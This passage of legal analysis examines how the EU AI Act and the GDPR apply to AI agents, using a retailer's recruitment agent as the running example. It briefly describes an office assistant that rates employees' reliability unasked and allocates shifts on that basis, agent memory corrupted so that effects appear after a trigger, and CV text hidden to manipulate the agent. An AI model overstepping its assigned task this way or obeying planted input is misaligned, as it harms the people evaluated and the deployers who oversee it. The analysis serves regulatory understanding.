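Applicants may be entitled to an explanation as well as a notice. Under Article 86, a person significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system listed in Annex III can generally obtain a clear explanation of the system's role in that decision. The retailer would struggle to give this explanation if the only record of the agent's reasoning is on a server it cannot access.

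### Which deployers must assess the effects on rights?

Article 26(9) requires deployers to use the provider's information in any data protection impact assessment the GDPR requires. The assessment analyses the risks that processing personal data poses to people. The retailer will almost certainly need one because it evaluates applicants automatically on a large scale. The assessment describes the processing the retailer has planned, but an agent may find new uses for the data. If the vendor adds a tool that lets the agent read applicants' public profiles, the retailer needs to revise its assessment before switching the tool on.

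Some deployers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. The duty covers bodies governed by public law and private entities providing public services, for any use in Annex III except critical infrastructure. It also covers any deployer that uses AI to evaluate people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance.

The retailer is in none of these groups, so it would not need an assessment. A city council that used the same agent to hire staff would need one, although the agent could harm applicants in the same way in both cases. A private bank would need one for an agent that scores borrowers, but not for one that ranks job applicants. Gardhouse and colleagues criticise this narrow scope and mention employment among the uses it leaves out.

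The assessment must describe how and how often the deployer will use the system, who is likely to be affected, and the specific risks to them. It must also cover human oversight and what the deployer will do if those risks materialise, including how people can complain. The deployer then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results. Under the amended Article 27(4), the deployer can refer to its data protection assessment, or copy relevant parts of it, instead of writing the same material again.

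Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that an occasional assessment is poorly suited to agents, because an agent's behaviour can change at any time. Article 27(2) partly addresses this by requiring the deployer to update the assessment when it considers that something in it has changed. However, the deployer has to notice the change first. The council would probably notice a new tool, but might miss a gradual change in how the agent ranks older applicants unless it compared results regularly.

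Two further rules in Article 26 apply mainly to the state. Public authorities must register their use of high-risk systems and may not use one that is missing from the EU database. Police who search for a suspect by running recorded images through an AI system generally need authorisation from a court or similar authority, within 48 hours at the latest. Article 26(12) requires every deployer to cooperate with any action the authorities take concerning the system.

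### Is a signature enough under the GDPR?

The GDPR still applies alongside Article 26, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* lists Article 22 of the GDPR among the rules that a recruitment agent triggers. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's recitals include online recruitment without human intervention as an example.

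A rejection may still fall under this rule even if a recruiter clicks to approve it. In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A recruiter who approves a list of 100 names without opening an application does not meet this standard.

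The Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. By analogy, the agent's ranking might be the decision if recruiters nearly always follow it. The analogy is not exact, because SCHUFA was a separate company and the Court wanted to prevent a gap in protection between the agency and the lender.

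Article 22 of the GDPR permits solely automated decisions only where they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Consent is a weak basis in recruitment, since an applicant who wants the job can hardly refuse. Under the guidelines, automated sifting may be necessary when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications for one post. A retailer that receives 2,000 a month across all its stores has a much weaker case for necessity. Even where the contract or consent exception applies, applicants must be able to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

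This rule may change, because the Commission proposed amending Article 22 in November 2025, in the same package as the Digital Omnibus on AI. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports that a draft Council compromise appeared to drop the proposed changes to the article's structure. The European Parliament was still working on the data protection proposal in May 2026.

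Article 22 of the GDPR may well be stricter for the retailer than Article 14 of the AI Act. Article 14 might allow recruiters to review only the 300 rejections near the threshold and a sample of the other 1,600, if the remaining risk were low enough. But Article 22 gives each rejected applicant an individual right, which a careful review of someone else's application does not satisfy. Unless an exception applies, the retailer must either have a person properly consider every rejection or stop the agent from rejecting people.

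## When does a deployer become the provider of an agent?

The retailer remains only a deployer while it uses the recruitment agent more or less as the vendor supplied it. If it changes the agent enough, Article 25 makes it the provider, and it takes on the duties in Articles 9 and 14. Changing an agent can be as easy as typing a sentence or connecting a tool, so a company could take on these duties without noticing.

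### The three triggers

Article 25(1), in Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, applies to any distributor, importer, deployer or other third party that does one of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It modifies the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose AI system, so that the system becomes high-risk.

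The simplest trigger is rebranding. If the retailer offers the agent to its franchise shops as "StaffFinder", it becomes the provider even if it doesn't change the software. For this trigger, the Act allows contracts to allocate the duties differently, so the vendor could agree to keep doing the risk management. The other two triggers have no such clause. For those, a contract can determine who does the work and who pays, but probably not whom a regulator treats as the provider.

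A deployer can become the provider by changing a system's intended purpose. This rule is oddly worded, because the Act defines the intended purpose as the one in the provider's own materials, which a deployer cannot edit. The rule must therefore refer to a deployer giving the system a new purpose. But it can't cover every use outside the manual, since the Act treats such use as misuse and expects the original provider to plan for it. The most workable test is whether the organisation decided on the new use. A store manager who once pastes five CVs into an office assistant and asks it to pick the best is misusing it, but an HR director who tells all recruiters to do this every week has given it a new purpose.

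A deployer that uses a high-risk agent for a new purpose without changing it might not become its provider. Suppose the retailer runs staff files through the unaltered recruitment agent before each round of dismissals. The trigger for a new purpose does not apply because the agent is already high-risk, and a substantial modification requires "a change to an AI system". The retailer would still breach its duty to follow the instructions for use. A regulator could reply that new standing instructions or a new data feed change the system, and in practice the new use would usually involve one or the other.

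### The new provider's duties and the first provider's help

A company that becomes the provider must ensure that the system meets all the requirements for high-risk systems. The retailer would need its own risk management process under Article 9. Under Article 14, it would have to design the oversight measures as well as supply the recruiters who carry them out. It would also have to write technical documentation, register the system and carry out a conformity assessment. For recruitment systems, the provider does this assessment itself, which saves the cost of an outside body but means the retailer would be vouching for software whose code it may never have seen.

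Under Article 25(2), the vendor stops being the provider of the retailer's version but remains the provider of the versions its other customers use. It must cooperate closely with the retailer. Under the 2026 amendment, this includes, where relevant, providing documentation sufficient to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access, for example for testing. A vendor that knows its agent misreads scanned certificates would have to tell the retailer. Trade secrets remain protected, so the vendor might let the retailer test the agent without revealing the agent's prompts.

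The duty to cooperate does not apply if the first provider clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. This exception helps a company that sells a general office assistant, but not the recruitment vendor, whose agent was high-risk from the start.

Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, an issue paper for the think tank CERRE, notes that the Act does not seem to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider. A provider that sells access through an interface to thousands of customers may have no other way to find out. Schnurr wrote before the amendment became law, and the amendment's list provides some of the detail on documents and access that the paper requested. It remains unclear where a provider must state its restriction and whether it must back it with technical safeguards.

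The paper is part of a series that received support or input from several CERRE members, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. CERRE states that those members are not responsible for the content. However, companies that supply general-purpose systems stand to benefit from the light duties Schnurr favours for routine updates.

Article 25(4) requires a provider to have a written agreement with its suppliers of tools, services and components, as well as models. Free and open-source tools offered to the public are exempt, but general-purpose models are not. If the retailer became the provider, it would need such an agreement with the company behind the underlying model, a company it may never have dealt with. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements.

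Schnurr notes that Article 25(2) has an exception for suppliers that forbid high-risk uses, but Article 25(4) does not. If a start-up builds a hiring tool on such a supplier's office assistant, the supplier owes it no cooperation under Article 25(2) but may owe it an agreement under Article 25(4). The Act does not settle this, but it would be sensible to let the supplier refuse both and to expect the start-up to build on something else.

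### When is a change substantial?

Under Article 3(23), a change made after release is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the intended purpose. The definition therefore excludes even a large change if the provider planned for it in that assessment, as well as any unplanned change that affects neither compliance nor the intended purpose.

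The word "affected" could also cover improvements. A better stop button affects compliance with Article 14, but requiring a new assessment for it would be strange. The Blue Guide, the Commission's non-binding guide to EU product rules, supports a narrower reading. As Schnurr summarises it, an unforeseen change creates a new product only if it changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk. The guide also allows a provider to skip repeat tests on anything the modification did not change.

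Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning after release are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Providers therefore have what Schnurr calls a strategic choice about how broadly to define that assessment. However, a vendor that writes "the agent may acquire further tools" has not assessed those tools, because nobody can evaluate the risks of an unnamed tool. It could instead plan for calendar software from three named companies, each tested with the same permissions.

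The retailer becomes the provider if it substantially modifies the agent, but if the vendor makes the modification, the vendor remains the provider and must assess the agent again.

### Changes that are common with agents

Applied to the recruitment agent, the definition might work out like this:

| Change | Probably not substantial | Probably substantial |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | The retailer switches on a calendar tool that the vendor has tested | The retailer connects a tool that searches applicants' social media |
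| Rewritten system prompt | The agent's emails become friendlier | The agent starts to infer personality from writing style |
| Wider permissions | The agent can see two more stores' calendars | The agent can send rejections without the approval the vendor built in |
| Accumulated memory | The agent remembers when managers like to hold interviews | The agent learns from managers' past choices whom to rank highly |
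| New underlying model | The model stays within limits the vendor set at the first assessment | The model changes rankings beyond those limits, or no limits exist |

Schnurr discusses a very similar retailer, whose tool ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The HR department then starts using the tool to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance and attendance data, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. Schnurr thinks these changes are probably a substantial modification if the first assessment did not anticipate them.

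Smaller changes to the same tool are harder to classify. The department might adjust the scoring weights and lower the shortlist cut-off on a settings screen. The vendor supplied that screen, so it presumably foresaw such changes, at least within the range it tested. The department might also use the tool for every job the company advertises. Schnurr finds it unclear whether this is a new purpose, since the tool is still used for recruitment. But a profile written for shop assistants is of little use for assessing accountants, and if the vendor's instructions limit the tool to entry-level jobs, the wider use is best treated as a new purpose.

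Memory raises a different problem because nobody changes the agent on a particular day. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini and colleagues note that the Blue Guide's test suits separate events such as software patches, while an agent may change continuously. The retailer can at least argue that it does not "make" a modification just by using the agent normally. The vendor decided to give the agent a memory and is better placed to limit what the agent stores.

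When the vendor replaces the underlying model for its customers, the retailer does not become the provider, because the change is the vendor's. Whether the vendor needs a new conformity assessment depends on what it planned. The allowance in Article 43(4) for systems that continue to learn fits poorly, since replacing a model is not learning, so the vendor has to rely on the words "foreseen or planned" in the definition of substantial modification. It could choose a set of test applications in advance and set the largest shift in results it will accept. If a new model moved an assumed 5% of the retailer's 2,000 monthly applicants across the interview cut-off, the outcome would change for 100 people a month, which is hard to call routine. The model's supplier might also update a model without renaming it, so the vendor should ask for advance notice in its Article 25(4) agreement.

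A series of small updates can add up to a large one. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider a periodic check of whether such updates together amount to a substantial modification, though this would raise compliance costs. The check seems worthwhile for agents, because otherwise a vendor could replace most of an agent in a year without reassessing it.

### General-purpose systems used in hiring

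In another of Schnurr's cases, a company licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the system a job description and a batch of CVs with a prepared prompt, and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given the chat system a new purpose, even though it has not altered the chat system itself.

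The case is less clear if the company gives the same system to all its employees as an office assistant. HR staff still screen applicants themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some have it compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees. Schnurr fears that a low threshold would turn many ordinary deployers into providers, including universities whose teachers use such a system to draft exam questions and sample solutions.

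The answer depends partly on whether the assistant evaluates anyone, which the Commission's draft guidelines treat as important for classification. An assistant that names the stronger candidate is evaluating people, while one that only copies each candidate's degrees into a table is not. The answer also depends on whether the company has adopted the practice. If the head of HR shares a comparison prompt with the whole team, that is good evidence that it has. A few employees' private habits are weaker evidence, although a company should not be able to avoid the duties by deliberately not asking how employees use the assistant.

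If the supplier marketed the assistant so broadly that it was high-risk from the start, the supplier would already be the provider, and the trigger based on a new purpose would not apply.

### Chains of agents and suppliers

Schnurr's hospital uses four high-risk systems from different vendors. The first estimates a patient's risk before surgery. The second uses that score to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and the third uses it to determine how sensitive the patient's alarms should be after the operation. The fourth helps allocate beds and plan discharges, based partly on the third system's output.

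The first vendor then recalibrates its system on newer patient data, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor planned this update in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But the other systems were validated on the old scores. Suppose the alarm system is more sensitive for patients with a risk score above 10%, and the update lowers one patient's score from 12% to 8%. That patient's alarms are now less sensitive, even though the alarm system itself has not changed.

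Under Article 25(1), nobody becomes a new provider here, because no single change was substantial. One solution is to follow the single-system approach in the Commission's draft guidelines and treat the hospital as the provider of the whole chain. That would make the hospital responsible for the combination, but a hospital that had bought four certified products would not expect to be the provider of a new one.

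A lighter solution relies on the existing providers. The alarm system's provider would have to cover the risk scores in its post-market monitoring, and could agree with the first vendor to be notified of updates. The recruitment agent needs the same protection, because if the background-check company's agent began to report a confidence score instead of "verified" or "not verified", the recruitment agent might treat a score of 70 as a poor grade.

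### A high-risk task that nobody assigned

Suppose an employer asks an AI office assistant to prepare a staff rota for December. The assistant can read emails and attendance records and, without being asked, rates each employee's reliability and gives the best shifts to the highest-rated. The Act lists allocating tasks based on personal behaviour as a high-risk use, but the employer only asked for a rota, and the supplier's terms exclude such uses.

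Article 25(1)(c) makes someone a provider only if they have modified the system's purpose. The assistant cannot become a provider this way, because only a person or organisation can be one. Schnurr concludes that the provision is not well suited to systems whose effective purpose emerges from their own behaviour, and asks the AI Office for guidance on who should be responsible.

The original provider is one candidate for responsibility. It chose to make the assistant this independent, and it could stop the behaviour for every customer at once, for example by blocking ratings of named employees. But if it is responsible despite a clear exclusion, the exclusion gives it little protection, and it would have to prepare for every listed use that the assistant might enter by accident.

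The employer could also be the provider, because it gave the assistant the records and a vague goal, benefits from the rota, and can read the result. The argument against this is that a step the employer learned about afterwards would make it the provider of a system it cannot redesign.

On a literal reading, nobody becomes the provider. Data protection and equality law would still protect the employees, but no one would have to assess the ratings under Article 9 or ensure that people can oversee them under Article 14. Employers would also benefit from giving vague instructions and not checking how the assistant carries them out.

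The best answer probably changes over time. When the assistant first rates the employees, no one has decided on a new purpose, and the literal reading is hard to avoid. Once the employer knows about the ratings, or would know if it read the explanation attached to the rota, continuing to use them is a decision, and it must either stop using them or accept the provider's duties. The original provider should be responsible if its marketing invited the use, for instance by promising to "take staffing off your hands". According to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission plans to issue guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain and on substantial modification, and these could settle the matter.

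### Can an agent with untraceable drift comply?

Nannini and colleagues distinguish three ways an agent's behaviour can change. An agent may choose among documented tools or look up documents, which is not a modification if the provider foresaw and tested it. It may update its model's weights from use, which could be a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it. Or its behaviour may drift in ways nobody anticipated, for example because its memory grows or it finds new combinations of tools.

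The paper claims that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently satisfy the Act. If the provider cannot detect the drift, it cannot tell whether the agent is still the system it assessed. It then cannot show that the agent meets the requirements on logging, oversight, accuracy and robustness, and its post-market monitoring also fails.

Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that this was "the current legal position, not a future regulatory risk", but the high-risk rules did not apply then and still do not. The claim is better read as a prediction about December 2027.

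It is fairly sound to infer that a provider who cannot show compliance does not comply, since providers must be able to demonstrate conformity when an authority asks. It is less certain that they must trace every change, because the Act's definition of an AI system allows for systems that adapt after deployment. It may be enough to notice that results have changed, even without knowing why.

A provider can often do that. Suppose the vendor runs the same 200 old applications through a copy of the agent every month, and random variation normally changes the result for ten of them (5%). If the variation is independent between applications, more than 17 changes would be rare, so 25 would be a strong sign of drift. Nannini and colleagues themselves cite a study by Rath that found that drift can be measured, although it develops unevenly and current monitoring tools are not designed to detect it.

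This test would miss behaviour that appears only in unusual conditions. Nannini and colleagues cite cases in which someone had corrupted an agent's memory and the effect showed only after a particular trigger. Their conclusion seems right for an agent exposed to that kind of change when there is no record of what its memory contained.

They also describe how a provider could remedy this by regularly saving versions of the agent's tools, memory and rules, comparing its behaviour with the original assessment, and reassessing it when the differences pass a set limit. The claim therefore covers only agents whose providers have not done this or cannot do it. The recruitment vendor could avoid much of the problem by erasing the agent's memory after each application. This would be harder with an office assistant that is useful because it remembers everything.

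### Agents already on the market

The exemption in Article 111(2) for systems already on the market ends when a system's design changes significantly. Changes before the start date do not count, so the vendor could release a major new version of the recruitment agent in November 2027 and keep the exemption, as long as it makes no significant design changes from the start date onward.

The article does not define a significant change. Recital 177 treats it as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, but that term refers to changes not foreseen in the initial conformity assessment, and an older agent may never have had one. On a strict reading, every later update to such an agent would be unforeseen, and any update that affected compliance would end the exemption. It would be fairer to compare the updated agent with the design and risks documented at the start date, if the vendor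 kept such records.

A frequently updated agent is unlikely to stay exempt for long. If the vendor updates it monthly, and we assume each update has a 10% chance of being a significant change, the chance of no significant change in the first year is 0.9 to the power of 12, or about 28%. The vendor may also have no choice about changing the agent, because it must replace the underlying model if the model's supplier withdraws it.

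The exemption also gives vendors a reason to keep an old model with known weaknesses. If authorities follow the Blue Guide's approach, a security fix that only reduces risk should not count as a significant change, which would remove the most harmful part of this incentive.

The retailer can also end the exemption. If it added video analysis to an exempt agent in 2028, the Act would start to apply, and the retailer would probably be the provider because it made the change. The vendor would have to help with documentation, but it may never have written the documents the Act requires.

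## Who will enforce the articles and settle what they mean?

Many open questions about Articles 9, 14 and 26 are questions of degree, such as how much residual risk is acceptable or how carefully a recruiter must review a rejection. Answers can come from four sources, which differ in legal weight:

| Source | Who issues it | Legal weight |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Voluntary, but gives those who follow it a presumption of compliance |
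| Guidelines | The European Commission | Not binding, though authorities are likely to follow them |
| Decision in a case | A national authority or the EU's AI Office | Binds the company concerned, which can go to court |
| Judgment | The Court of Justice of the European Union | Final on what the Act means |

The answers will probably arrive in roughly that order. A court needs a dispute, and nobody can breach these three articles before December 2027.

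### One finished standard

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write standards for high-risk AI systems. According to the European Parliament's research service, the two bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline in August 2025. By late October 2026 one harmonised standard was out, and the rest were still in development.

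That standard, EN 18286, covers quality management. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation in the Official Journal to 14 October. The October date matters more because Article 40 grants the presumption of compliance only once the Journal has cited a standard.

EN 18286 sets out how a provider should organise its governance, documentation and control of a system over the system's life, mainly to comply with Article 17. The recruitment agent's vendor could follow it fully and still not know whether 0.6 corrupted rankings a month is acceptable, so the claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that the standard "changes everything" is too strong.

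Even the legal benefit is slightly uncertain, because Article 40(1) grants the presumption for the section of the Act that contains Articles 9 and 14, and Article 17 is in the next section. The amended Article 40(2) refers to a presumption for both sections, so lawmakers evidently expected EN 18286 to provide one.

An authority can still act against a provider that benefits from the presumption. It can find that a standard has shortcomings, and under Article 82 it can order measures against a system that complies with the Act but endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

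### Do the draft standards deal with agents?

The draft on risk management, prEN 18228, will matter most for Article 9. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the version that went out for comment in May, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The vendor would therefore still choose its own threshold but would have to justify it. An annex covers how to set such criteria for interference with fundamental rights, where existing methods are weakest.

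Article 9(2)(a) does not mention misuse, but the draft standard lists it under risk identification, so a provider following the standard would have to consider it at that step. A note adds that misuse can be intentional or unintentional. Another note covers the behaviour of "all types of relevant users", which may include an applicant who hides text in a CV, depending on how the standard defines a user.

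This text may already be out of date. DIN, the German standards institute, now lists its edition of the draft as withdrawn (*AI Risk Management*, 2026).

A single standard, prEN 18229-1, was originally meant to cover logging, transparency and human oversight, and AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025) still describes it that way. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government, lists three separate parts, and Part 1 now covers only logging. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows that the events Part 1 covers include those that may indicate a substantial modification and those that help a deployer monitor the system. Logging both would be useful for an agent whose behaviour drifts.

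Part 3, on human oversight, is the most relevant to Article 14. DIN sells the full draft from about €105 but publishes the contents list, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), for free. Its headings include the time available to react, overload, testing for automation bias, and the "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". Another covers limits on the residual risk that a provider may leave to the deployer's measures. Agents raise these problems, but no heading names agents, and the headings do not show how strict the rules are.

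Gardhouse and Oueslati, of the think tank The Future Society, want the Commission to ensure that the standards address agents explicitly, ideally before the high-risk rules apply. Their priorities are human oversight of autonomous agents, data that an agent collects continuously in changing contexts, and accuracy and robustness in open-ended tasks, which often have no single right answer to test against.

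The headings on oversight suggest that the drafters have at least noticed the difficulty, and a general rule on reaction time can cover agents without naming them. But the criticism remains persuasive for risk management, because a standard that prescribes only a process lets two vendors test nearly identical agents against very different thresholds. An annex with worked examples of agents would leave vendors less freedom without setting one threshold for every product.

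Any such addition may have to wait for the standard's second edition, even if a well-founded comment about agents supports it. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that if the vote after the public comment period is positive, the two bodies can skip the final vote and leave the comments for the next version. They call this an exceptional and temporary measure. According to DIN, the German comment period for the oversight draft ended on 7 October 2026.

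If the standards are not published, Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself. The missed deadlines are one ground for doing so, but the Commission must also conclude that no suitable standard is likely within a reasonable period. That is hard to argue while drafts are out for comment. Common specifications would be stricter than standards, because a provider that did not follow them would have to show that its own solution was at least equivalent.

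### The guidelines still to come

In Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on several matters that this subject depends on:

- the requirements for high-risk systems in Articles 8 to 15, including risk management and human oversight
- responsibilities along the value chain under Article 25
- deployers' duties under Article 26
- substantial modification

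Article 96 sets no date for any of these. The only date it sets, 1 August 2027, is for guidelines on how the Act's rules fit together with product-safety law. The Commission also has a poor record of meeting such deadlines. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* describes the delay to the classification guidelines, due in February 2026, as the second missed deadline. The new guidelines must take account of relevant harmonised standards, so late standards could delay them too.

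Guidelines are not binding, but Article 99 requires member states to take them into account in their rules on penalties. If the vendor followed a guideline that the Court of Justice later rejected, it would have to change the agent. An authority could hardly call the vendor negligent, however, and negligence affects the size of a fine.

### Who supervises the vendor and the retailer?

National market surveillance authorities will do most of the enforcement. Financial supervisors normally handle systems that banks use in their financial services, and data protection authorities or similarly independent bodies handle systems used in policing, migration and justice. Each member state decides which authority is responsible for the recruitment agent.

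The 2026 amendment gave the Commission's AI Office exclusive power over a large category of agents. Under the new Article 75(1), it supervises AI systems based on a general-purpose model if the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the model and the system. It also supervises AI systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. The same-developer rule has exceptions, including for regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice.

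The national authority supervises the recruitment agent because the agent's vendor uses another company's model. If the model's developer bought the vendor, the AI Office would probably take over supervision of the vendor, even if the agent did not change. The national authority would still supervise the retailer, because the AI Office supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group. Both authorities would then examine the same rejections, with the AI Office looking at the agent's design and the national authority at how the retailer used it.

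The AI Office can inspect premises, order a company to explain its system and make it keep data as evidence. It can accept binding commitments instead of finding an infringement. If a company refuses to cooperate, the AI Office can impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or worldwide turnover for each day of delay.

### Self-assessment and incident reports

Article 43 requires providers in seven of Annex III's eight areas, including employment, to assess their own systems, so no outside body has to check the recruitment agent before its release. The vendor then signs a declaration of conformity, taking responsibility for compliance, and keeps the declaration for ten years.

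Providers of biometric systems, by contrast, can choose self-assessment only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Without either, they must pay an outside assessor, so the delay in the standards could mean extra expense for them as well as uncertainty.

Under self-assessment, the company that stands to gain most from a lenient reading of "acceptable" is the first to interpret the word. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven high-risk areas through a delegated act, but it must consider whether there are enough qualified assessors. For agents, there may be too few.

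After release, the vendor must follow a written plan for monitoring how the agent performs. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for this plan by February 2026. Under the amended Article 72, the Commission is instead to issue guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, which leaves vendors three months before the rules for Annex III uses apply.

The provider must also report serious incidents to the authority where they occurred, as soon as it establishes that its system probably caused them. Article 73 sets these outer limits, counted from when the company becomes aware of the incident:

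| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |

The wording leaves some doubt about when the period starts, because it refers to the awareness of the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer". If the agent sends an applicant's health details to a stranger and the retailer notices on 5 March, the vendor's deadline may be 20 March even if the retailer doesn't tell it until the 15th. A contract that requires the retailer to tell the vendor about such incidents the same day would be safer.

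A provider can send an incomplete report and finish it later. While it investigates, it must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect the search for causes, even if it wants to stop the fault quickly. For an agent, such changes probably include clearing its memory, rewriting its prompt or switching to another model.

### A rejected applicant complains

In March 2028, a 57-year-old with long experience working in shops is rejected for a job and suspects that the agent ranks older applicants low. The exemption for older systems does not cover the agent. All dates and figures in this case are assumptions.

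The applicant can ask the retailer to explain the agent's role in the decision and can complain to the market surveillance authority. Article 85 gives the right to complain to anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement, so a trade union could complain too. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the article does not entitle the applicant to compensation or a new interview. Equality or data protection law is the better route to those remedies.

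If the authority has sufficient reason to think the agent presents a risk, it must evaluate whether the agent complies with the Act. Once it identifies a risk of discrimination, it must also cooperate with the national bodies that protect fundamental rights, which would normally include the equality body. The equality body can obtain documents through the authority and, if these do not settle the matter, ask the authority to have the agent tested.

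The vendor has to give the authority full access to whatever documentation and training, validation and test data the authority needs. The risk file should show which thresholds the vendor set before testing and whether it ever compared results by age. The authority can demand the source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and has exhausted other methods or found them insufficient.

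Source code would reveal little anyway, because another company's model does the ranking. If the authority can't finish its investigation because it lacks information about that model, it can ask the AI Office, which must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. The retailer must also cooperate, and should hand over its logs and its records of how recruiters reviewed rejections. If the applicant had waited seven months to complain, the retailer might lawfully have deleted the logs.

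The best evidence would probably come from a test in which the authority submits 400 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent age. If age made no difference and there were no ties, the older applicant would rank lower in about 200 pairs, and chance would rarely move that number by more than 20. A result of 240 would be strong evidence of bias.

If the bias comes from the agent's design, the authority would act against the vendor. If a manager at the retailer had told the agent to prefer recent school leavers, it would act against the retailer. The authority can order the company to correct the agent, withdraw it from sale or recall it, normally giving it no more than 15 working days. For software that runs on the vendor's servers, a recall can mean disabling it for existing customers.

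If the vendor does nothing, the authority must impose its own restrictions and notify the Commission and the other member states. If it does so on 3 July 2028, other authorities have until 3 October to object. If one does, the Commission has until 3 January 2029 to decide whether the restrictions were justified. If nobody objects, the restrictions stand and the other member states must take appropriate measures too.

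The vendor can also challenge the authority in a national court, which can ask the Court of Justice what Article 9 means. The Court's answer would be the most authoritative, but it probably wouldn't come before 2030. Challenges to AI Office decisions go directly to the EU courts.

Many disputes will never reach court, because nobody has a reason to litigate if the vendor corrects its agent promptly. The vendor must correct every affected system it has supplied in the EU, including those in countries whose authorities saw no problem. The strictest authority could therefore set the standard for a product across the EU in practice, even if no court has confirmed that authority's reading of the Act.

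### How large can the fines be?

Providers that breach their duties, including those in Articles 9 and 14, and deployers that breach Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Companies that give an authority misleading information can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1%. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts, and the 2026 amendment extended this rule to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger.

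Suppose the retailer has a turnover of €2 billion and the vendor, a small company, has €8 million. The retailer's maximum fine is then €60 million and the vendor's is €240,000. The lower maximum protects small vendors from ruin, but the company that designed the agent then risks a far smaller fine than the company that bought it. An order to switch the agent off would probably be a more serious threat to the vendor than the fine.

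These are maximums. Member states write the detailed penalty rules and can provide for warnings instead of fines. An authority must consider how many people the breach affected, whether it was intentional or negligent, and how far the company cooperated. It must also consider any fine that another authority has imposed for the same conduct, which matters if the data protection authority has already fined the retailer for automated rejections.

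### Do the authorities have the expertise?

Around the time of the missed February 2026 deadline, Digital Watch reported that several member states had not yet designated their enforcement bodies. An authority designated late has less time to hire people who can test an agent, and it competes for them with the companies it supervises.

The volume of logs is also a problem. An inspector who spent ten seconds on each of the retailer's 144,000 log entries from six months of use would need 400 hours to read the records of one customer of one vendor. Authorities will have to sample the logs or analyse them with software. Both methods work only if vendors record events in a usable form, which is a good reason to finish the logging standard.

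The Act lets authorities share some of this work. They can investigate jointly, with the AI Office coordinating, and the Commission must designate testing centres that can give them independent technical advice. The AI Office can appoint outside experts and recover its full costs from companies that break the rules. It must also publish its decisions on infringements and binding commitments, so a small national authority assessing its first AI agent could use the reasoning in them.
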